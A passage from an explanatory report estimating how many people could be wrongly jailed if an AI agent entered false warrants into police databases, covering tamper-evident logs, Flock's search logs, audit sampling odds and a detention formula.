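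Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*. It requires the record's author to certify that the content is accurate. It is also broader than California's law. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers any "police report or other law enforcement record" created with generative AI. That wording could arguably include a warrant entry written by an agent, although lawmakers probably had written reports in mind.

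### Logs that reveal tampering

An insider who can edit the log can hide a false record's origin or blame someone else. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent it. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

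Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), proposed linking records in a chain, so that each new hash depends on the one before it. In a log with three entries, the computer calculates the first hash from the text of entry 1, the second from the text of entry 2 plus the first hash, and the third from the text of entry 3 plus the second hash. If somebody later edits entry 1 to blame clerk 8 instead of clerk 12, recalculating the chain gives three hashes that don't match the originals.

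| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit to entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk 12 enters a warrant for Carl | 4f9a | b207 |
| 2 | Clerk 8 cancels Ann's warrant | 91c3 | 6e5d |
| 3 | Clerk 12 changes Ben's birth date | d06b | 3a18 |

The edit changes all three hashes, even though the text of entries 2 and 3 is unchanged. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate and save the hashes so that the chain still looks consistent. To guard against this, the agency regularly sends the latest hash to outside witnesses, such as a court and a newspaper. If a court received d06b on Monday and the log produces 3a18 for the same three entries on Friday, somebody has changed the log. Several witnesses are better than one because they can compare their copies to check that the agency sent them all the same hash.

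Checking one old entry in a chain can require recalculating every later hash. Ralph Merkle's *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987) describes a faster arrangement, now called a Merkle tree. The computer hashes each of the three entries, combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into a new hash, and combines that with the hash of entry 3. The final hash, called the root, goes to the witnesses. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the agency provides its text and the hashes of entries 1 and 3, so anyone can recalculate the root.

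For a log of one day's 10.8 million NCIC transactions, the proof would need at most 24 hashes. An agency could also prove to Carl's lawyer that Carl's entry was in the log without showing the lawyer anyone else's.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted hash trees for logs kept on a computer that nobody fully trusts, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their design depends on auditors repeatedly checking for proof that the computer has not rewritten anything, because tampering goes undetected if nobody checks. Estonia has used a system based on hash trees since 2012 to protect several state registers, including health and court records.

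A tamper-evident log can prove that an entry was made and that nobody changed it later, but not that the entry was true. If an agent enters the false warrant for Carl, the log will preserve it. The log also cannot reveal an action that the system never recorded.

### Flock's "permanent" logs

The dispute over Flock's number plate cameras is a practical test of what logs can do. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) calls the company's logs "permanent" and "tamper-proof" and says they record who searched what, when and why. A spokesperson told The Marshall Project (2026) that the logs cannot be changed, which essentially means an officer who abuses the system cannot hide it.

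H.C. van Pelt disputes this in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*. Van Pelt, who writes for HaveIBeenFlocked, a website critical of the company, compared eight downloads of the public search log from West Des Moines, Iowa. The log covers the previous 30 days, so downloads from consecutive days should be nearly identical. But between each download and the next, 2.6 to 7.1 per cent of the entries that should have stayed the same disappeared, and an equal number of different entries replaced them. Seventeen entries disappeared and later came back.

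This does not prove that anyone tampered with the log. Van Pelt suggests that the log may draw on several copies of the database, and that some copies may not be available each time. The sample is also small, with about 200 lines in one comparison, and van Pelt has not confirmed that the more detailed logs available to police have the same fault. Still, an auditor needs a log that is complete as well as unaltered. If Flock gave outside witnesses a daily hash of its full log, they could check whether the stored entries had changed without relying on the company's description.

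### How misuse comes to light

Even if Flock's logs are as reliable as the company claims, somebody has to read them. The Institute for Justice's list gives these examples of alleged misuse:

| Agency | Alleged searches | Period | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | 10 days | Audit |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | 2 months | Victims looked up their own plates |
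| Katy, Texas | More than 2,000 | 11 months | Not stated |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Several years | A reporter's inquiry |

The Little Rock audit suggests that a department can catch an officer quickly when it checks. In Jefferson Parish, evidence had apparently been building up in the log for years before a journalist asked about it. These cases support Flock's argument that logs help to prove misconduct more than they support any suggestion that logs expose it by themselves.

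Victims' complaints exposed most of the officers in the Institute for Justice (2026) database. At least five cases began with journalists, and audits caught at least six officers, though a complaint may have prompted some of those audits. Colleagues sometimes notice too, as in a case the database lists from Chesterfield County, Virginia, where police arrested an intelligence investigator after other employees reported concerns.

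Internal detection may be improving. In April 2026, Flock launched Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches for a supervisor to review. By August, about a third of its customers had turned it on, and Flock planned to make it mandatory by the end of the year, according to Techlicious. The company also announced an automatic lockout that suspends a flagged user until an administrator approves their return. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering misuse by his deputies. Flock also credits it with uncovering a case in Albany, Georgia, that led to the arrest of five officers.

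Security Management's *Clocking Flock* points out that many of the changes Flock announced in August work only if its customers enforce them. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, called them "window dressing" in Fortune (2026), because officers would still decide whom to search for without asking a judge. His objection would apply even if Flock's tool caught every misuse.

HaveIBeenFlocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* reports that Flock has removed names and number plates from the logs that agencies receive of searches across its network. There is a good reason to remove these details, because publishing them would expose drivers to anyone who downloaded a log. But the change may also have made improper searches harder to discover, since the victims in Milwaukee found the searches by looking up their own plates in published logs. A private lookup service could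 still let people find searches for their own car without showing them anyone else's.

All these cases involve improper searches, whereas a false warrant is more likely to come to light when the person arrested on it objects. The few known detection times for faulty data range from two days (the Police National Computer deletions) to more than seven years (one warrant in OTA's 1979 sample), with the false murder tip in Philadelphia taking 72 days. These times are probably too short to be typical, since they leave out false records that nobody has found yet.

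### What an audit can find

An auditor can find a false warrant before police arrest anyone on it. State agencies must audit every local agency with NCIC access at least once every three years, and the FBI also audits a sample of local agencies. The auditors compare entries with the documents behind them, so they should notice that Carl's record has no warrant behind it if it is in their sample.

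The chance that a random audit will include a false record is often small. If a share *f* of records is false, a random sample of *n* records contains at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one record in 1,000 is false and the auditor checks 300, this probability is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent.

| Share of records that are false | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 3,000 |
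|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A sample of 300 is realistic because it is close to the smallest state sample Woodard described. Wisconsin's sample of 346 entries had no errors, but that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9 per cent.

The table also assumes that auditors draw their sample from the whole database. If they first choose a few agencies and sample only from those, they will miss false records that are all in an agency they did not choose. If they choose 12 of a state's 300 agencies at random, any particular agency has only a 4 per cent chance of being included.

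State audits can vary widely in thoroughness. In 2011, GAO's *Missing Children* reported on how six states checked whether police were entering missing children into the NCIC within two hours. One state reviewed all its records and another reviewed none. The FBI had not set minimum standards for these audits. These findings cover only one deadline for one kind of record.

Some audits also rely on what agencies report about themselves. A questionnaire in the Department of Justice's *CJIS Audit & Survey* (2019) asks whether the person who enters a record is ever the one who double-checks it. If an AI agent both entered and checked records, the agency ought to answer yes, but a clerk might reasonably answer no because an agent is not a person.

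Auditors can also work in the opposite direction, from original documents to the database. West Virginia took more than 1,300 arrest records from 30 agencies and looked for them in the state's central database. This reverse audit is good at finding missing records, such as a warrant that an agent wrongly deleted. It would not find Carl's warrant, because that warrant has no original document to start from.

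Logs that show which records an AI agent entered would make audits much more effective. Suppose a county has 10,000 warrants and its agent entered 500 of them, including 20 false ones. An auditor who checks 300 warrants at random has about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the log shows which 500 warrants the agent entered, an auditor who checks 75 of those at random has a 96 per cent chance.

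### Too many alerts

Software could examine every transaction as it happens and flag the unusual ones, a method known as anomaly detection. Its main problem is false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of the NCIC's 10.8 million daily transactions, it would produce 1,080 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 23 full-time staff every day.

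Reviewers would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. If five false records a day entered the system and the software caught four of them, only about one alert in 270 would point to a false record. Reviewers who reject hundreds of alerts in a row are likely to start rejecting them without looking carefully, and a clerk may come to accept an agent's entries in the same way.

Most NCIC transactions are probably searches, which cannot create a false warrant. If entries and changes made up 1 per cent of the total, monitoring only those would reduce the false alarms to about 11 a day. A single county that enters 20 warrants a day would have only one false alarm a day, even with software that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them. But a small county has little past activity to compare new entries with.

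Like a limit on bulk changes, this software is better at catching an agent that suddenly malfunctions than one that makes an occasional mistake. Random audits complement it because they can find false records that look normal.

### Tracing the other false records

A log may be most valuable after somebody has found the first false record. If the log identifies the agent and its version, the agency can list every other record the agent entered. Without such a list, other false records may not be found until police stop the people named in them. The Home Office needed about four weeks to give British police forces a list of the records it had wrongly deleted.

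The agency would then have to decide what to do with the agent's other entries. If 20 of the agent's 3,000 warrants are false, suspending all 3,000 protects 20 innocent people but also hides 2,980 genuine warrants, some perhaps for violent crimes. It would usually be better to keep the records visible with a warning that officers must not arrest anyone on one of these warrants until the court has confirmed it.

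Because the NCIC's log includes searches, the FBI should also be able to find the officers who looked up a person named in a false record while the record was active. Those officers' agencies could then check whether the officers had held anyone because of the record. This would help identify people who were released at the roadside and never complained.

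## Estimating how many people could be detained

To estimate how many wrongful detentions a batch of false records would cause, one has to work out how many of the people named in it the police would check, hold and jail before anybody removed the records. There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for police databases, but a short formula gives a rough one:

D = N × (1 − e^(−λT)) × h × (1 − s)

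- D is the number of people who end up in custody because of a false record.
- N is the number of people who have a false record.
- λ (lambda) is the average number of times a year that police check a person against the database.
- T is how long the records survive, in years.
- h is the chance that an officer who gets a hit acts on it by holding the person.
- s is the chance that a later check, such as hit confirmation, stops the detention from going further.

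If checks happen at random, the chance that police check someone at least once while the record exists is 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the average number of checks a year and T is the number of years the record exists. At 0.2 checks a year, police check a person once every five years on average, but the chance of at least one check in any five years is 63 per cent, because police check some people more than once and others not at all.

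In this example with invented values, 1,000 people have false records, and police check each of them an average of 0.2 times a year. Each check has an even chance of leading to detention, and each detained person has an even chance of being released after a later check, before reaching jail. If the records last 30 days, police check about 16 people, detain eight and take four to jail.

| Record life (invented values) | People checked | Held at the roadside | Taken to jail |
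|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 year | 181 | 91 | 45 |
| 5 years | 632 | 316 | 158 |

D leaves out drivers who are held in handcuffs for half an hour and go home when the confirmation fails, though they were wrongfully detained too. Dropping the last term, (1 − s), includes them and doubles the total in this example.

### How often police check people

The best evidence on λ comes from a federal survey that asks people aged 16 or older about their contacts with the police over the previous 12 months. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) estimates that 49.2 million people, or 18.5 per cent, had contact. Most of them had approached the police or been in a traffic accident. Police started the contact with 20.3 million people, or 7.6 per cent, and 12.4 million of those were drivers in traffic stops.

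The formula λ = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, converts the share of people who have contact with police in a year, p, into a yearly rate, λ. Counting only contacts that police started gives a λ of about 0.08. Counting only stopped drivers, who are 4.7 per cent of people aged 16 or older, gives about 0.05. Counting every contact gives 0.2, which happens to match the invented value above, but this assumes that police run a warrant check in every contact, including when someone phones to report a burglary.

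The survey measures contacts rather than record checks. An officer may let a driver go with a warning without searching the name, or may search the names of passengers too. The survey also leaves out people in prisons and other institutions. The share of people with a contact that police started also changed over time, falling from 11.1 per cent in 2018 to 9.8 per cent in 2020 and 7.6 per cent in 2022.

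### Low, central and high cases

λ is the only input with a roughly comparable measurement. The others are mostly guesses, so the range between the low and high cases is wide.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False records (N) | 20 | 1,000 | 31,000 | Guessed |
| Checks a year (λ) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.2 | Inferred from measured contacts |
| Record life (T) | 30 days | 5 months | 5 years | Central inferred, others guessed |
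| Officer acts (h) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Guessed |
| Later check works (s) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Guessed |
| **People checked** | 0.08 | 33 | 19,600 | |
| **Held at the roadside** | 0.02 | 16 | 17,600 | |
| **Taken to jail (D)** | 0.001 | 8 | 15,900 | |

The low value of N comes from the earlier hypothetical example of an agent that created 20 false records in one county, and the high value from that of a supplier whose faulty agent created two a week at each of 300 agencies for a year. The central value for record life is the age by which a new NCIC record should have had its first validation. The high value of five years is a guess, though the oldest closed warrant in OTA's 1979 sample had stayed in the file for more than seven.

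There is no good figure for h. Officers may not act on a hit if, for example, the driver looks nothing like the description or is outside the area where the other agency will collect a prisoner. The value of s could be close to 1 if the clerk who answers the officer checks the court's own file and close to 0 if the clerk rereads the false entry, so 0.5 is little more than a guess.

In the low case, there is about one chance in 1,000 that anyone goes to jail. In the central case, eight people go to jail. The high case gives almost 16,000 over five years. It requires every input to be bad at once, so it should be read as an outer limit.

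The table below shows which guesses affect the estimate most. Each row starts from the central case of eight jailings and changes one input to its low or high value.

| Input changed | Jailings with the low-case value | Jailings with the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| False records (N) | 0.2 | 254 |
| Record life (T) | 1.6 | 82 |
| Checks a year (λ) | 5 | 20 |
| Later check works (s) | 0.8 | 15 |
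| Officer acts (h) | 4 | 15 |

The estimate depends far more on the number of records and how long they last than on how often police stop people. For short periods, the formula is close to simple multiplication, so halving the time the records last nearly halves the number of jailings. Using the 2018 rate of police contact would raise the central total only from eight to 12.

A police force could avoid some of this guesswork by recording how many hits its officers acted on and how many of those the entering agency then rejected. Within a year, it would have its own values for h and s.

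### From people to days in jail

The harm from wrongful detentions depends on how long people are held as well as how many are held. Among wrongful jailings, average lengths have been published only for cases of mistaken identity. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2013) identified 100 people whom the city had arrested in error over about seven years. Together they spent more than 2,000 days in jail, or about three weeks each, and one man spent 211 days. According to the Southeast Missourian, lawyers suing the city separately counted 82 people and 1,397 days, or about 17 days each.

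Most detentions may be shorter than averages like these. The ACLU of Colorado's *Plaintiffs' and Intervenor's Notice of Submission of Redacted Summary Judgment Response* (2012), a court filing against the city of Denver, lists ten mistaken detentions lasting from two days to almost three months. The average is about 17 days, similar to the St. Louis average, but the median is only four days. Three long detentions account for most of the total time. The typical detention may be even shorter than four days, since the lawyers chose these examples to persuade a judge.

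The eight people in the central case would spend a total of about 33 days in jail if each were held for four days, or about 160 days at the St. Louis average of 20 days each. In the high case, the total would be between 63,000 and 317,000 days. People released at the roadside add almost nothing to these totals, because eight drivers held for 20 minutes each lose less than three hours combined.

Cases that reach the news are a poor guide to how long wrongful detentions last. Among the face recognition arrests, Porcha Woodruff was in custody for less than half a day and Christopher Gatlin for 17 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Multiplying the central case by 17 months would give more than 4,000 days, which is far too high. Long detentions are more likely to become known, because a person held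 for 17 months has a strong reason to find a lawyer and the lawyer has a strong reason to take the case, while someone held for an afternoon probably just goes home. The list of face recognition arrests that Yu and Wessler compiled has 14 names, gathered over about seven years, which is fewer people than Los Angeles County used to jail by mistake in an average month.

Figures for mistaken identity also may not apply to invented warrants. A man jailed on a false warrant in his own name can't point to a fingerprint or tattoo that doesn't match, as he could if the warrant were for someone else, so he might be held longer. But a court that looks for his case won't find one, and a prosecutor will have no file to take to a hearing, which might shorten his detention. Nobody seems to have data on which effect is larger.

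### Comparison with ordinary mistakes

Los Angeles County's roughly 296 mistaken jailings a year, counted before 2012, are a useful comparison because they did not involve AI agents. With the central values, it would take about 36,000 false records to jail 296 people, or about 15,000 if the records lasted a year instead of five months.

Other cities had the same problem on a smaller scale. Civil rights lawyers alleged about 70 wrongful jailings a year in Denver, and the 100 people the Post-Dispatch reported in St. Louis work out to about 14 a year. Together, the three places had about 380 known cases a year. The high case averages about 3,200 a year, more than eight times as many, but spread over 300 agencies.

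All three local counts are probably too low. The ACLU of Colorado complained that Denver did not systematically track mistaken arrests. When the city searched court orders by keyword, it found 291 clear cases, which the ACLU's lawyers called "the tip of the iceberg". HuffPost notes that the St. Louis reporters found their 100 cases using limited information about a small sample.

Sheriff's officials in Los Angeles told the Los Angeles Times that police had arrested many of the victims on a separate charge before anyone linked them to the wrong warrant. Some of those people would have spent time in jail anyway, and the false link only made their stay longer, so counting every victim overstates how many people were jailed because of the error.

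*Statement from Director of Operations Eddie Roth* reports about one misidentification a month in St. Louis out of 2,500 or more arrests, or 0.04 per cent. As in Los Angeles, the rate among warrant arrests would be higher, since many of the 2,500 arrests must have been of people caught at or near the scene of a crime.

### If the first arrests expose the rest

The formula assumes that the false records last for a fixed time, but the first arrests may well lead officials to discover them. Suppose each jailing has a 10 per cent chance of leading officials to the agent and all its other false records. They would then find the batch after about ten jailings on average, whether it held 5,000 records or 50,000, although the larger batch would reach the tenth jailing sooner.

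This makes a big difference to the high case, in which police would at first jail about 14 people a day. If each jailing had even a 1 per cent chance of exposing the batch, officials would on average find it after about 100 jailings, or roughly a week. If they then needed four weeks to identify the other records, as the Home Office did after its mass deletion, police would jail about 385 more people in the meantime. The total would be under 500 instead of almost 16,000.

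This argument's weak point is that somebody has to connect the arrests. If the jailings in the high case were spread evenly, each of the 300 agencies would have about 11 a year. St. Louis had more than that for seven years, and a newspaper had to investigate for a year to count them. A sheriff's office with a dozen deputies would notice 11 bad warrants a year sooner than a big city would, but it could still correct each one separately and blame the clerk. The high case is therefore unlikely but possible, and much depends on whether the supplier compares complaints from different customers.

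### Checks that fail together

Treating s as a single number is another simplification, because it stands for several checks, and those in Los Angeles often failed one after another. The Los Angeles Times' *Sheriff Lee Baca to create task force to address wrongful jailings* describes the usual sequence. The arresting officers compared the name, birth date and driving licence number, the police station took fingerprints, and the jail then reviewed the prints again and compared the warrant with the prisoner's details. The people in the newspaper's count went to jail despite these checks.

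This was partly because some warrants had no fingerprint number, which weakened the fingerprint checks at both the station and the jail. Deputies also often overlook prisoners' complaints because inmates make so many false ones, according to William McSweeney, the sheriff's chief who led the review.

Three checks that each miss 10 per cent of false records would reduce the central case from eight jailings to almost none if their errors are independent. If all three miss the same records, the number would fall only to 1.6.

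Shared failures also make the average misleading. Suppose the checks are equally likely to all catch the whole batch or all miss it. The central case still averages eight jailings, but the actual number would be either zero or 16, so a county that planned for eight would have planned for too many or too few.

### When police go looking

The formula also assumes that police come across people only by chance, but they go out to serve warrants as well. Officers arrested Maria Elena Hernandez at home, so her arrest did not depend on a chance encounter. If officers went looking for 10 per cent of the people in the central case and found them all, the number jailed would rise from eight to about 32. Of the formula's assumptions, this is the one most likely to make the central estimate too low.

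It is hard to judge how much too low the estimate is. Officers who plan a visit have more time to read the file than officers at a traffic stop, so they might catch more of the false warrants before detaining anyone. The extra time would not help someone like Hernandez, whose warrant was itself wrong. Many police forces also have more warrants than they can serve, and may never look for most of the people named in them.

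### Uneven contact with the police

Police are much more likely to contact some people than others. In the federal survey, the share of people who had a contact started by police ranged from 3.4 to 15 per cent across age groups. These differences hardly affect the estimate for one year, because the survey's 7.6 per cent is already an average across everyone. Over longer periods, they make the formula's estimate too high.

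Suppose 900 people average 0.02 checks a year and another 100 average 0.62, so that the overall average is still 0.08. The formula predicts that police will check 330 of the 1,000 within five years. The real number would be about 181, because officers would keep checking the same people. Those people could be detained more than once, and D doesn't count repeat detentions. About a quarter of the people in the St. Louis investigation were held repeatedly, one of them five times, according to Reason (2013). A county's total can look small even when a few residents account for many of the detentions.

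The estimate also uses the national rate, which is appropriate only if the people named in false records are typical of the population.

### Is the risk catastrophic, local or minor?

Writers on AI risk usually reserve the word "catastrophic" for mass deaths or damage on a similar scale. The best case for using it here starts with the high estimate, in which almost 16,000 people would go to jail for a combined total of up to 870 years, and some of the stops would turn violent. In the survey by Tapp and Davis, about 0.2 per cent of people whose latest contact was started by police or followed a traffic accident said that officers had used a weapon or other serious force on them, which includes pointing a gun. At that rate, it would happen to about 35 of the 17,600 people held at the roadside, though officers who believe they have found a wanted criminal are probably quicker to draw a gun than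 the average officer at a traffic stop.

The formula leaves out the harm from police losing trust in the warrant database. If they learned that thousands of warrants were false but could not tell which, they would have reason to doubt every hit, and they would let some dangerous people go. This harm is the strongest part of the argument. But courts would still have their own files, and police could go back to the slower process of checking each warrant with the court while somebody repaired the database. Even the high case does not amount to a catastrophe in the usual sense, and it depends on 300 agencies failing to notice the same fault for five years.

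There is a reasonable case for calling the risk minor. The central estimate is eight people wrongly jailed, fewer than Los Angeles County once jailed by mistake in two weeks. The estimate is also conditional on 1,000 false records already existing, and there seems to be no publicly known case of an AI agent entering even one false warrant. If the chance of such a batch in a given year were 1 per cent, the expected number of jailings would be 0.08 a year. An agent that cancelled stale warrants promptly could easily prevent more detentions than that.

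The national average would understate the risk in a county where the false records were concentrated. Suppose all 1,000 were in one county and lasted a year, and that its officers and checks performed as badly as in the high case. At the central rate of police contact, about 62 people would go to jail. Denver's alleged total is about 70 mistaken jailings a year, so if that figure is right, one piece of software could nearly double the number in a city like Denver.

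Counting only days in jail also understates the harm of such a mistake. St. Louis police arrested Shannon Renee McNeal, a bus driver, in front of her children while looking for a woman with a similar name who had been murdered seven months earlier. Because of the mistake, McNeal lost her home, $15,000 and, for a while, her job. After Maria Elena Hernandez spent two days in custody, her family still owed a bail company $2,000, and she had a $1,470 bill for a medical examination that jail staff had ordered. Phillip Reed, whom police arrested on his brother's warrant, said he later failed background checks for two jobs.

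"Serious local risk" therefore best describes the situation in a county that lets an agent enter warrants and has no separate source to check them against. If a county's agents can only read records or draft them for a clerk, they add only a little to the risk from mistakes its staff already make.
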